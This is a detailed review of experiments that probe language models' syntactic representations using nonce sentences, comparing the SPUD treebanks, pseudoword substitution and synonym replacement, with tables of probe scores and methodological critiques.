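Arps and colleagues compared SPUD with the part-of-speech method of Gulordava and colleagues in a small human evaluation. Annotators saw an original sentence and a nonce version from each method, unlabelled and in random order, and judged whether each was grammatical. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much two annotators agree beyond chance, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

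| Language | Sentences | Annotators | SPUD: grammatical | Part-of-speech method: grammatical | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 153 | 2 | 72.5% | 9.5% | 0.58 |
| English | 39 | 2 | 78.2% | 35.9% | 0.51 |
| French | 30 | 1 | 86.7% | 0% | – |

The gap is large in every language, so SPUD is very likely the better method. The exact percentages are much less certain. The French figures come from one person's judgement of 30 sentences, and sampling error alone means SPUD's true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 95%. Agreement between annotators in the other two languages was only moderate.

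The comparison also doesn't show which part of SPUD helped, because the older method lacked both the dependency matching and the language-specific repairs. In French, one uncorrected article, as in "le arbre" for "l'arbre", makes a whole sentence ungrammatical, so the missing repairs may explain much of the 0%.

The annotators also judged which nonce sentence was closer in syntax to the original. They preferred SPUD for 81% of the German sentences, 71% of the English and 87% of the French. Agreement on this question was poor, with a κ of 0.17 in German and 0.09 in English. However, the two annotators gave the same answer for 73% of the German items and 56% of the English ones.

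Even with SPUD, annotators rejected more than a quarter of the German sentences and about a fifth of the English ones. A single error makes a whole sentence ungrammatical, so these rates don't measure the share of tree links that are wrong. Ungrammatical input nevertheless remains a possible cause of a small fall in a probe's score. The ratings don't cover the 2022 Penn Treebank data, where Arps and colleagues expect more errors because the earlier procedure replaced function words and made no repairs.

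Grammatical substitutes can fail in the opposite way, by making sense. For example, "Shanna, I spoke with Per tonight about this" became "Kim, I spoke with Google yesterday about this". Arps and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher for text that a model predicts less well. For mGPT, a multilingual autoregressive model, the new sentence's perplexity was about a quarter of the original's. Such cases are uncommon, as at least three quarters of the nonce sentences had higher perplexity than their originals in every setting. An experimenter can find them by calculating the perplexity ratio for each pair.

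### Substitutes that split into more tokens

Rare and invented words usually split into more tokens than the words they replace, and the splits may not line up with the endings. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from GPT-4o. It splits the Italian pseudoword "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", keeping a real diminutive ending intact, but splits "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", none of which is a useful clue. This also happens with real words, such as the French verb "entrons", where the ending "-ons" is only part of the token "rons". An ending that marks a plural or a verb for a human reader may therefore be much less clear to the model.

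Chen and colleagues also had five models choose which of two pseudowords was closer in meaning to a real Italian word. Only one model matched Italian speakers' choices more often than chance, and only with one of two prompts. An older method based on short letter sequences matched them 66% of the time. The task tested meaning rather than grammar, so the results are only indirect evidence that models miss grammatical endings.

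The experimenter must then turn several token vectors into one word vector. Arps and colleagues averaged them in 2022, while Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used only the first. In BERT, the first token's vector can include information about the rest of the word, but in GPT-2 it can't, because GPT-2 attends only to earlier tokens. If GPT-2's tokeniser splits "drenes" into "dren" and "es", the first vector contains nothing about the ending meant to mark the word as a verb. Using only the first vector may therefore explain some of GPT-2's losses on pseudowords. Averaging the vectors or using the last one avoids this problem.

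Capital letters can also change the tokens. SPUD turned the all-capitals sentence "SHE KNOWS GREAT FOOD AND DINING EXPERIENCES" into "She solicits Swedish election And rabbit outlets", so it changed the capitalization as well as the words. A simple check is to count each word's tokens before and after replacement, then separately score the words whose count stayed the same. Requiring equal counts from the start is stricter but leaves fewer substitutes.

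### Leakage and missing matches

If researchers also train a probe on corrupted text, they need separate substitutes for training and testing. Otherwise the probe may learn a particular substitute's role in training and recognise it in the test. Arps and colleagues took substitutes for the training text from sections 0 to 18 of the Penn Treebank, and those for the evaluation text from sections 19 to 24. The two sets of substitutes can still overlap, because both parts of the treebank are English news text and contain the same common words. Ruling out memorised words completely would require two lists that share no words.

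SPUD draws its substitutes from the test portion of each treebank, which keeps them separate from the training data but limits the choice. The ratio of distinct words to total words fell by 19% in English and 33% in French. A few words that fit a rare context are probably used repeatedly, so an unusual one could affect many test sentences.

Sometimes no substitute fits. La Malfa and colleagues changed fewer words than planned when WordNet had no suitable synonym, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell kept the original word when no pseudoword had the right tag. SPUD replaced from 36% of all words and punctuation marks in French to 47% in Arabic. Verbs were the hardest to match, with only 46% replaced in Russian and 50% in French, because many have a combination of dependents that no other verb in the treebank shares. The verbs left in place are likely to be those with the most complicated structures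 around them, so a probe that relies on particular verbs can still use them in the harder sentences. Reporting the share replaced for each word class lets readers judge how large this effect could be.

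## Replacing a third or two thirds of the words

The largest test of same-class replacement is the 2022 experiment by Arps and colleagues that produced the "snaking group" example. They used about 38,000 Penn Treebank sentences for training and 5,500 for evaluation. They made two corrupted copies, replacing a third of the words in one and two thirds in the other with words from the same dependency context. They trained probes on either the original or a corrupted copy and scored them against the original phrase-structure trees.

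### Models and probes

The experiment covered four models. BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet have twelve layers each, and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, has six. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was trained more. XLNet learns to predict words in varying orders, so its representation of a word can also reflect the words on both sides of it. All four were released between 2018 and 2020.

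The probes are linear classifiers. For each possible label, a probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation, and it chooses the label with the highest sum. Training adjusts the weights θ to minimise

−Σⱼ log P(tⱼ | sⱼ) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

The first term penalises the probe for assigning a low probability to the correct label tⱼ of example sⱼ. The other two terms keep the weights small, with λ₁ and λ₂ both set to 0.001. Arps and colleagues chose a weak probe so that a good score would reflect the representations and not the probe's computation.

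In two of the three tasks, the probe receives a word's vectors from all layers at once, almost 10,000 numbers per word in the twelve-layer models. The vectors include those from layer 0, so the probe can use lexical cues directly.

When a task concerns two words, the probe receives their representations concatenated. This worked much better than averaging them, which loses the order of the words. On the task of naming the phrase two words share, RoBERTa's accuracy was 82.9% with concatenation and 63.9% with averaging. A linear probe adds up the contributions of the two words separately, so it can't learn that a particular pair of words belongs together. If it finds a connection between them, the language model must already have encoded some sign of it in at least one of the representations.

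### The three tasks

One of the treebank's sentences is "The luxury auto maker last year sold 1,214 cars in the U.S." The probes had to do the following:

- **Lowest common phrase:** name the type of the smallest phrase that contains two given words, out of 28 types. For "luxury" and "maker" it is a noun phrase, and for "maker" and "sold" it is the whole sentence.
- **Phrase boundaries:** decide whether a word starts, continues or ends its smallest phrase, or is a phrase by itself. A harder version also asks for the phrase type.
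- **Whole trees:** predict labels for each word from which a program can rebuild the full tree.

The table shows the main labels for the second half of the sentence.

| Word | Place in its smallest phrase | Smallest phrase shared with the next word | Depth relative to the previous pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| sold | Start | Verb phrase | +1 |
| 1,214 | Start | Noun phrase | +1 |
| cars | End | Verb phrase | −1 |
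| in | Start | Prepositional phrase | +1 |
| the | Start | Noun phrase | +1 |
| U.S. | End | – | – |

The last two columns are enough to rebuild this part of the tree. "Sold" and "1,214" share a verb phrase, and "1,214 cars" is a noun phrase one level below it. "Cars" and "in" share only the verb phrase, so the noun phrase must end at "cars". A separate label marks phrases of a single word.

Reconstructing whole trees is the hardest task, because each depth is relative to the one before, so a single wrong number can misplace several later phrases. The labels also can't express every tree. For example, they miss a noun phrase that contains only a quantity phrase such as "$80.3 million". Some of the shortfall on clean text therefore comes from the method, not the language model.

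### What corruption cost

Arps and colleagues trained probes on corrupted text, then tested each one on both clean sentences and sentences with the same share of words replaced as in training. RoBERTa's results are below, given as accuracy for the first three tasks and labelled F1 for whole trees.

| Training text | Test text | Common phrase | Boundaries | Boundaries with phrase type | Whole trees |
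|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 82.8 | 96.0 | 91.2 | 82.6 |
| One third replaced | Clean | 81.1 | 95.3 | 90.5 | 80.9 |
| One third replaced | One third replaced | 79.7 | 94.4 | 89.2 | 77.8 |
| Two thirds replaced | Clean | 79.3 | 94.5 | 89.3 | 78.3 |
| Two thirds replaced | Two thirds replaced | 77.4 | 93.3 | 87.1 | 72.8 |

Replacing two thirds of the words lowers the whole-tree score by 9.8 points. Training on corrupted text accounts for 4.3 of these points, and testing on it accounts for the other 5.5.

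The two losses have different causes. The language model is frozen, so in the first step both probes receive the same representations of the same clean sentences. The 4.3-point loss therefore comes from training the probe on corrupted sentences, which may have kept it from learning cues from meaning or may have been harder to learn from. In the second step, the probe stays the same and the sentences change, so the 5.5-point loss must come from the corrupted sentences. Either their representations show the tree less clearly or the original tree no longer fits them.

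In every task, the probes trained on corrupted sentences did better on ordinary sentences than on corrupted ones, even though a probe usually does best on the kind of text it was trained on. Something about the corrupted sentences therefore makes them harder to parse.

Scores on the other tasks fall less, by 5.4 points for common phrases, 2.7 for boundaries and 4.1 for boundaries with phrase types. But a small fall from a high score can mean many more errors. On the simple boundary task, the error rate rises from 4.0% to 6.7%, an increase of two thirds.

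The other models show the same pattern on whole trees. The last row gives results for a version of BERT that keeps its trained word vectors but has random weights in all its other layers.

| Model | Clean / clean | One third / clean | One third / one third | Two thirds / clean | Two thirds / two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 82.6 | 80.9 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 72.8 |
| XLNet | 80.5 | 79.0 | 75.2 | 75.4 | 69.9 |
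| BERT | 80.4 | 77.7 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 69.6 |
| DistilBERT | 79.9 | 77.7 | 74.1 | 74.8 | 69.7 |
| Randomised BERT | 51.4 | 49.6 | 46.1 | 48.0 | 44.7 |

RoBERTa's lead over randomised BERT falls from 31.2 points on clean text to 28.1 with two thirds of the words replaced, so about 90% of it remains. If the lead had depended on both words in each neighbouring pair being unchanged, only about a ninth of it, or 3.5 points, would have remained. This is good evidence that familiar word pairs explain little of what the trained model adds.

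The 90% figure is slightly too high because it comes from comparing RoBERTa with a randomised version of a different model. BERT's lead over its own randomised version falls from 29.1 to 24.9 points, so 86% of it remains.

### How much the results vary

A fall of several points could be noise. To check how stable their trees were, Arps and colleagues reconstructed trees from RoBERTa twice for the same data and scored one set against the other, which gave a labelled F1 of 96.3. Scoring trees from RoBERTa against trees from XLNet gave only 81.8, so the two models differ from each other about as much as each differs from the correct trees. Arps and colleagues conclude that the models make different syntactic generalisations.

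One repeated run is enough to show that the differences between models are not just noise from training the probe, but it doesn't show how much the scores depend on which substitutes the procedure drew. In the later experiments with the SPUD treebanks, Arps and colleagues retrained the dependency probes and redrew the substitutes several times, and the largest standard deviation was 0.35 points. If the phrase-structure scores vary about as little, the falls of 4.3 and 5.5 points are real, but the 0.1-point difference between BERT and XLNet on clean text could be due to chance.

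### The condition nobody ran

The design does not include a probe trained on clean text and tested on corrupted text. The appendix reports results for all four models, but only under the same five conditions.

This missing condition matters because most published probes were trained on ordinary text. A probe trained on nonsense can adapt to it, so its score shows what a probe can recover from the representations of nonsense sentences, not which information the ordinary probe used to get 82.6.

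If the ordinary probe had scored about 73 on the two-thirds text, the same as the retrained one, retraining would have made no difference, and the whole fall of almost ten points would come from the corrupted sentences. If it had scored 60, it would have depended heavily on cues that corruption removes, but the retrained probe could have recovered more than half of the loss by using other cues. The published scores fit both possibilities. Arps and colleagues ran this condition in the SPUD experiments, but with dependency trees and a different kind of probe, so those results can't supply the score missing from the table.

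### More training data shrinks the gap

The drop in score depends partly on how much text the probe is trained on. In pilot experiments, Arps and colleagues found that fewer than 10,000 sentences were enough for a high score on clean text. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 38,000 sentences reduced the difference between scores on clean and corrupted text.

The first version of the paper shows how large this effect is. There, Arps and colleagues trained the boundary probes on only 10,000 sentences. These are RoBERTa's scores for boundaries with phrase types:

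| Training sentences | Clean / clean | Two thirds / two thirds | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.7 | 81.5 | 9.2 |
| 38,000 | 91.2 | 87.1 | 4.1 |

The extra sentences added half a point on clean text and 5.6 points on corrupted text. On the simple boundary task, the drop shrank from 5.7 points to 2.7. The evaluation set also grew from 2,500 to about 5,500 sentences between the two versions, but this is unlikely to explain such a large change.

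For common phrases, the drop shrank from 10.7 points to 5.4. That comparison is weaker because the first version used a training sample with extra examples of rare phrase types and a test set of only 200 short sentences.

So about half of the fall in the first version came from too little training data rather than from missing information in the representations. The whole-tree probes used all 38,000 sentences in both versions, and their scores are identical. Their fall of 9.8 points might also shrink with more data. An experimenter could easily test this by corrupting each training sentence several times with different substitutes.

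### Two explanations for the remaining fall

The results give some evidence on the two explanations that Arps and colleagues considered, continued reliance on meaning and ungrammatical substitutes.

The replacements can make a sentence ungrammatical. In one test sentence, "The company had sought increases totaling $80.3 million, or 22%" became "Half company did rejected efforts surrounding $656.5 million, & 124.5 yen". "Half" and "the" have the same part-of-speech tag, as do "did" and "had", but neither "half company" nor "did rejected" is grammatical English. The probe still found the verb phrase, and it grouped the two amounts correctly, which it had failed to do in the original. In the SPUD paper, Arps and colleagues acknowledge that ungrammatical replacements like these are more likely in the 2022 data.

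Randomised BERT's results also point to a problem with the text. Its layers never learned which words make sense together, yet its whole-tree score falls by 5.2 points with one third of the words replaced, more than RoBERTa's 4.7, and by 6.7 points with two thirds replaced. Odd grammar or unusual substitutes would lower the score of any model, trained or not. With two thirds replaced, RoBERTa's score falls by 9.8 points, about three more than randomised BERT's. Subtracting one model's fall from another's is a rough method when they start 31 points apart, but it suggests that lost meaning accounts for a minor part of RoBERTa's fall.

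The same comparison gives a similar result on the smaller tasks. With two thirds of the words replaced, RoBERTa's lead over randomised BERT barely changes for common phrases, from 23.4 to 23.1 points. It grows from 22.2 to 23.2 for boundaries, and from 32.3 to 36.1 when the probe must also name the phrase type.

None of this rules out some reliance on meaning. A better test would be to score the probes only on corrupted sentences that people had marked as grammatical. If the scores didn't fall on those sentences, broken grammar would be the cause of the original fall.

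### Which layers hold the trees

Arps and colleagues also trained probes on one layer at a time. The embedding layer did worst and the middle layers did best. Accuracy rose earlier in RoBERTa than in BERT, and it fell in the last layers of all the models, which Arps and colleagues attribute to those layers specialising in predicting words. For common phrases, a probe trained on a single middle layer (4 or 5 in RoBERTa, 6 to 8 in BERT) beat the probe trained on all layers.

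These results, which come only from clean text, show that the trained layers add information about phrase structure that is not in the word vectors. A layer 0 probe on the corrupted sentences would have shown how much of the 72.8 came from the usual roles of the substitute words. Randomised BERT is the closest replacement for this control because it starts from the same word vectors as BERT, but its random layers may blur the information in those vectors.

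### Whether different neurons hold syntax and meaning

The paper also argues that different neurons capture syntax and semantics. A neuron here is one of the numbers in a representation. After training a probe for phrase boundaries, Arps and colleagues ranked the neurons by their importance to the probe, then compared the rankings from clean and corrupted text. The table gives the share of top-ranked neurons that two rankings have in common, alongside the share expected by chance.

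| Neurons compared | Clean and one third | Clean and two thirds | One third and two thirds | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 21.2% | 16.2% | 15.2% | 1% |
| Top 10% | 25.4% | 20.7% | 26.6% | 10% |
| Top 50% | 59.1% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 50% |

The top neurons for clean text overlap little with those for corrupted text, and the top neurons for the two corrupted copies overlap about as little with each other. The paper suggests that probes trained on corrupted text focus more on syntax and less on semantics. This does not explain why the two corrupted copies differ, since both would push the probe towards syntax and should therefore produce similar rankings.

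A simpler explanation is that many neurons carry the same information and each probe relies on a somewhat different subset of them. The paper's other neuron results support this. For phrase boundaries, 20% to 30% of the neurons gave the same accuracy as all of them, and it made little difference whether those neurons were top-ranked, bottom-ranked or chosen at random. The paper doesn't report ranking the neurons twice on the same text, which would have shown how much overlap to expect when the text is unchanged.

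Functions can also be separate without using separate neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for separate subspaces, which are sets of directions that can each involve every neuron. They trained a linear transformation to bring paraphrases close together in one subspace, and sentences with the same grammatical template but different words close together in another. Syntax and semantics separated into different subspaces even though they shared many neurons. The overlap between neuron lists, whether low or high, is therefore only weak evidence about whether functions are separate.

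### Whether syntax and semantics can be separated

The abstract of the 2022 paper concludes that semantic and syntactic knowledge in the representations "can be separated". The tree scores support only the narrower claim that a linear probe can recover most of the phrase structure when the words no longer make sense together. Showing that the two kinds of knowledge are separable in both directions would also require disrupting the syntax and checking that the meaning survives, which the 2022 experiment didn't include.

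A newer study tested both directions without replacing words in the input. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, worked mainly with DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. For each sentence, they averaged the representations of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush" share such a sequence. The average S keeps what these sentences have in common and blurs their different meanings. They then removed the part of the sentence's representation X that points in the direction of S:

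X − (X · S / |S|²) S

To remove meaning in the same way, they used the average of the sentence's translations into six languages.

Removing the meaning average did not significantly reduce the similarity between sentences with the same structure, but removing the structure average had a stronger effect on the similarity between paraphrases. Acevedo and colleagues therefore found only a partial separation, in which syntax depends less on meaning than meaning does on syntax. This agrees with the corruption results, where most of the phrase structure survived the loss of meaning, and is a reason not to assume that most of the meaning would survive the loss of phrase structure.

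Their measure of syntax is less detailed than a parse tree, however. They point out that two sentences can have the same parts of speech but different structures. In "I ate the mango with a spoon", "with a spoon" describes the eating, whereas in "I liked the twist in the plot", "in the plot" describes the twist.

### Newer models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the 2022 experiment on a current language model, so the 72.8 and the 90% come only from four small models from 2018 to 2020. Corruption might affect most current large models differently, because they are ordinary autoregressive models like GPT-2 and none of the four is.

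The gap is typical of the field. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 studies of syntax in language models, with a cut-off in July 2025. BERT and its variants accounted for 58% of the results. Probing studies of models that see both sides of a word fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, possibly because researchers had become more aware of the limits of probing.

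Studies of newer models have mostly addressed other questions. Diego-Simón and colleagues probed Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B but did not test the effect of replacing words. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* covers 13 models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen families, and compares sentences with different kinds of embedded clause. The word-replacement test could be repeated on one of these models without a new method, because the treebank, the replacement procedure and the linear probes work with any model whose internal vectors are available.

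## Testing an unchanged probe on nonsense sentences

In 2022, Arps and colleagues left out one condition, a probe trained on clean text and tested on corrupted text. Three other experiments used this design, which has three steps:

1. Train a probe on the representations of ordinary sentences, then freeze it.
2. Replace words in the test sentences and run the new sentences through the language model.
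3. Score the probe's output against the original trees.

The probe can't adapt to nonsense, so a stable score is stronger evidence here than in the 2022 experiment. A drop in score is harder to interpret, because the new vectors may be unlike the ones the probe was trained on. The drop ranges from about 4 points to almost 30, even when scores on English are similar.

### Pseudowords

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained probes on 9,444 sentences from an English web treebank and tested them on another 1,398, first as written and then with pseudowords. They used the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, which have 24 layers each, and kept whichever layer did best on ordinary sentences.

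They compared the structural probe with a perceptron probe, which also predicts distances but is trained to produce the correct tree rather than accurate distances. They scored the perceptron probe by UUAS and the structural probe by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the predicted distances are in the same order as the true ones.

With the perceptron probe, the three models lost an average of 15.4 UUAS points on the pseudoword sentences, but all three still beat every baseline. BERT scored 20.4 points above a baseline that combined context-free word vectors with position information. So the representations still contained a good deal of contextual information that the probe could use.

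The structural probe's results were worse. The table shows how far each model scored above the majority-tree baseline, which picks the most frequent links for a sentence of a given length.

| Model | Lead on ordinary sentences | Lead on pseudoword sentences | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.078 | 0.037 | 53% |
| RoBERTa | 0.074 | 0.017 | 77% |

The baseline's score is the same on both texts, so BERT's own correlation fell by only 0.041. The loss looks large as a percentage because BERT's lead was small to begin with.

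GPT-2's correlation fell to 0.580, just below the 0.584 baseline that comes from linking each word to the next. But GPT-2 still beat this baseline on UUAS, so the result depends on the probe and the measure. The paper reports no repeated runs, so the gap of 0.004 could also be noise.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell argue that the probes use meaning when it is available, and that the fall in performance may reflect a weakness of the probes. They do not conclude that the models lack syntax, and they write that judging the models would require training the probes on pseudoword sentences too.

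An earlier parsing experiment supports this caution. Kasai and Frank trained one parser on ordinary words and another on tags alone, and the first did substantially worse on corrupted text. Both parsers had the correct tags, so the first had the information it needed, but it had learned to depend on the words. Hiding words at random during training greatly reduced the problem. A frozen probe may likewise score lower than the representations would allow.

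However, nonsense can also impair the model itself, at least in harder sentences. *Does BERT really agree?* tested BERT's choice of verb form without a probe. BERT lost little accuracy on meaningless sentences with a simple structure. But in several sentence types where another noun came between subject and verb, as in "The gift in the origins reflects", its accuracy fell close to the 50% expected from guessing. BERT did well on meaningful sentences of the same types.

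### Real words in five languages

Arps and colleagues tested unchanged probes on their SPUD treebanks, using multilingual BERT (mBERT) and the autoregressive mGPT. Their probe, DepProbe, has two linear parts. One predicts each word's label, including which word is the root, and the other predicts distances between words. A program then builds the tree by starting from the most likely root and repeatedly attaching the remaining word closest to the tree so far, which gives every link a direction.

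The table shows the scores on the original sentences, with the change on nonce sentences in brackets. "Labels" is the share of words with the correct dependency label.

| Language | mBERT labels | mBERT UAS | mBERT LAS | mGPT labels | mGPT UAS | mGPT LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 82.8 (−5.5) | 63.1 (−7.3) | 55.5 (−8.3) | 85.2 (−7.7) | 59.5 (−12.6) | 53.4 (−13.5) |
| English | 87.1 (−2.3) | 74.2 (−3.8) | 67.9 (−4.1) | 82.8 (−5.2) | 58.9 (−5.5) | 52.2 (−6.5) |
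| French | 89.3 (−2.0) | 76.0 (−4.4) | 70.4 (−4.3) | 87.5 (−2.8) | 69.6 (−6.2) | 64.0 (−6.7) |
| German | 92.7 (−1.7) | 84.4 (−3.4) | 80.2 (−4.0) | 92.6 (−3.6) | 84.2 (−6.8) | 79.9 (−8.1) |
| Russian | 88.2 (−1.5) | 75.4 (−3.2) | 69.2 (−3.1) | 88.7 (−3.0) | 75.6 (−5.4) | 69.6 (−6.0) |

In English, the probe on mBERT keeps 94% of its LAS and the probe on mGPT keeps 88%. The lowest figure is 75%, for the probe on mGPT in Arabic. Arps and colleagues conclude that the probes learn syntax independently of meaning. The scores support this for most of the tree, although the substitute words' usual roles still help the probes, as the embedding-layer probe showed.

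Arabic has the largest falls in both models. The nonsense text may be part of the cause, since SPUD's only repair rule for Arabic is to remove short-vowel marks, and the human evaluation did not cover Arabic. The embedding layer also lost more LAS in Arabic than in English, 5.9 points against 3.2. A shortage of training data is a less likely cause, because the Arabic and English treebanks are about the same size.

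### Links and labels

The probe lost more points on links (UAS) than on labels in both multilingual models and all five languages. Arps and colleagues suggest that a word's label is easier to guess from the word itself, while finding its head takes more context. The head of "the", for example, could be any of several nouns.

Results from the embedding layer support the first half of this explanation. In English, this layer gives the correct label for 65.4% of words but the correct head for only 45.6%. The trained middle layers of mBERT add 21.7 points for labels and 28.6 for heads. The gains differ more in German, at 18.1 points for labels and 34.7 for heads.

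The drops on nonce sentences are weaker evidence. The embedding layer contains no contextual information, yet it also loses more on heads than on labels in every language (3.5 against 1.6 points in English, for example). A larger drop on heads therefore doesn't show that nonsense damaged the contextual information.

The contrast between labels and heads also depends on whether one measures the fall in accuracy or the relative increase in errors. Probes make fewer errors on labels to begin with, so a small fall in accuracy can raise label errors by a large proportion. In English, accuracy for mGPT fell by 5.2 points on labels and 5.5 on heads, but label errors rose by 30% and head errors by only 13%. Label errors grew proportionally more than head errors in nine of the ten combinations of model and language. In the other, mBERT in Russian, both grew by about 13%.

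Among the English-only models, RoBERTa lost more points on heads (3.6) than on labels (2.5), but GPT-2 lost more on labels (4.5) than on heads (3.6). Arps and colleagues attribute the reversal to GPT-2's low starting UAS of 53.1, which left less room to fall.

### Masked and autoregressive models

mGPT lost more than mBERT on every measure in every language. Arps and colleagues think this is because its context is one-sided. In ordinary text, mGPT may anticipate a noun like "flight" after "I prefer the morning". In nonsense, such guesses are less reliable, and mGPT can't revise the earlier representation when the noun arrives. mBERT can use the noun from the start. A small manual analysis by Arps and colleagues found that one-sided context could explain many errors that only the autoregressive models made.

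German and Russian allow the fairest comparison because mGPT and mBERT scored within half a point of each other in LAS on the original sentences. In both languages, mGPT's LAS fell about twice as much as mBERT's on the nonce sentences, and a difference in starting level can't explain the larger fall. In Russian, mGPT went from slightly ahead of mBERT to 2.5 points behind.

But the models differ in much more than the direction of attention. mGPT has 24 layers and mBERT has 12, and they have different tokenisers and training data. mGPT's training text gave extra weight to Russian and languages of the same region. Arps and colleagues acknowledge that separating these causes would require comparing models that differ in only one respect.

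The result is less clear for the English-only pair. RoBERTa lost 4.0 points of LAS and GPT-2 lost 4.6, while both lost 3.6 points of UAS. When Arps and colleagues measured how much less predictable the text became, mGPT was more affected than mBERT, but GPT-2 was less affected than RoBERTa, the reverse of their order on LAS. They therefore suggest that training data and tokenisation, rather than the type of model, may cause some of these differences.

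Comparing links where the head comes first with links where the dependent comes first would also test the explanation. Arps and colleagues report this comparison, but probably with the two directions swapped. By their definition, the dependent comes first in only 37% of English links and in 67% of Arabic ones. But in Universal Dependencies, English articles, subjects and prepositions normally come before their heads, whereas most Arabic modifiers follow theirs.

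If the directions are swapped, mGPT's English labels fell more for dependents that follow their heads (7.0 points) than for those that precede them (3.9). One-sided context should have the opposite effect, because a later word's representation can include information about its head. But the dependents that come first include many articles and prepositions, which SPUD leaves unchanged, and mBERT shows the same pattern with a smaller difference. This makes the breakdown poor evidence for or against an effect of one-sided context.

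### When changing two words is enough

La Malfa and colleagues reached a much more negative conclusion in 2022, and again in a revised version in 2023. They describe syntactic representations as brittle because changing one or two words per sentence ruined the probes' output.

They compared vectors from four models: GloVe and Word2Vec, which give each word a fixed vector, and BERT and RoBERTa, which take the sentence into account. For BERT and RoBERTa, they probed the last layer and the fifth and ninth from the end. They used six collections of English text and four tasks: rebuilding the dependency tree, tagging parts of speech, finding the root, and estimating the depth of the tree. They replaced words with synonyms, words proposed by GPT-2, or random vocabulary words.

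The table shows how many UUAS points the probes lost with up to two words replaced per sentence.

| Vectors | Synonyms | GPT-2's words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 24.4 | 26.2 | 28.2 |
| Word2Vec | 11.5 | 12.3 | 13.9 |
| BERT, last layer | 16.1 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| BERT, ninth from last | 28.1 | 29.9 | 28.3 |
| RoBERTa, last layer | 17.5 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| RoBERTa, ninth from last | 21.5 | 23.8 | 23.7 |

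On the other tasks, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 44 to 61 points for finding the root and by 26 to 35 points for estimating tree depth. Replacing the first word caused most of the drop. With up to three words replaced, UUAS fell by more than half for every kind of vector. Results varied widely between the six collections, with a standard deviation of about 11 points for the 28.1 in the table.

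### Substitutes, metrics and probes

These drops are several times larger than those on the SPUD sentences, even though SPUD replaces far more words. A few things could explain this.

The choice of substitutes doesn't explain the disagreement. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the probe's accuracy on BERT's ninth-from-last layer by 28.1 points, and replacing them with random words lowered it by 28.3. Synonyms preserve most of the meaning and hardly change the parse, so if the probe had lost accuracy because the sentences became meaningless or ungrammatical, random words should have lowered it much more. Something in the procedure seems to be sensitive to almost any change.

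The measured effect of corruption depends heavily on the metric. When synonyms replaced the original words, UUAS for one layer of BERT fell by 28.1 points, but Spearman correlation for the same layer fell by only 0.0035. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the correlation is too lenient, and give an example in which two different four-word trees have a correlation of 0.65. They also found that corruption shifted the predicted distances by different amounts for different words while the correlation stayed high. These findings are also a reason for caution about the structural-probe results of Hall Maudslay and Cotterell.

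But the choice of measure can't explain why UUAS fell so much further than the scores on SPUD, because UAS is stricter than UUAS and fell by only 3.8 points for mBERT in English.

The way the scores are averaged matters more. For each sentence, La Malfa and colleagues generated several corrupted versions and recorded only the one on which the probe did worst. Their published algorithm records no change for a sentence if the probe improved on it. The other experiments averaged over ordinary random substitutes.

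Suppose, as a made-up example, that corrupting a sentence lowers the probe's score by 4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10. That spread is realistic, since one wrong link in a 15-word sentence lowers the score by 7 points. If we draw the scores of ten corrupted versions independently from a normal distribution and keep the lowest, the average drop becomes about 19 points, even though the probe and the substitutes are the same.

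The probes also differ greatly in size. DepProbe's distance component for mBERT is a linear map with 128 × 768 weights, or about 98,000. La Malfa and colleagues used three-layer non-linear networks with around ten million parameters, which take the vectors for a whole sentence as input. A network of this size can fit details of its training sentences that don't carry over to slightly different ones.

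The part-of-speech results suggest that this happened. With up to two words replaced by synonyms, the probe on GloVe vectors tagged about 6.5 fewer words correctly per sentence. GloVe vectors don't depend on context, so every word that wasn't replaced kept the same vector. A probe that tagged each word separately could have made at most two more errors per sentence. The other errors must have come from the probe changing its tags for words whose vectors had not changed.

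In BERT and RoBERTa, the replaced words change the other vectors only slightly. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, was 0.93 for the BERT layer that lost 28.1 points. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that probes overfit, and that the apparent emergent structure may be a fit between particular sentences and their trees.

La Malfa and colleagues' results therefore show that large probes can be very sensitive to small changes in the worst case, but they are weak evidence that the syntactic information in the representations is fragile. A linear probe's average loss on the same sentences would be a useful comparison. They also ran linear probes, but released those results only with their code.

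### Why pseudowords hurt more than real words

The pseudoword and SPUD experiments are easier to reconcile. Both average over sentences, use small linear probes, and take their English sentences from the same treebank. The table compares their results with those from a version of SPUD that matches substitutes by part of speech alone.

| Substitutes | Models | Measure | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
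| Real words from the same dependency context | mBERT | UAS | 3.8 |
| Real words with the same part of speech | mBERT | UAS | 8.2 |
| Pseudowords with the same part of speech and inflection | BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, average | UUAS | 15.4 |

The models and probes differ, so the exact gaps mean little. But with the model and probe held constant, looser matching more than doubled the fall for real words. The fall with pseudowords was almost twice as large again, even though a made-up verb has no known requirements that could conflict with the sentence. The number of replacements is unlikely to explain this larger fall. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't report the share of words they replaced, but they had no pseudowords for past-tense verbs and left those in place.

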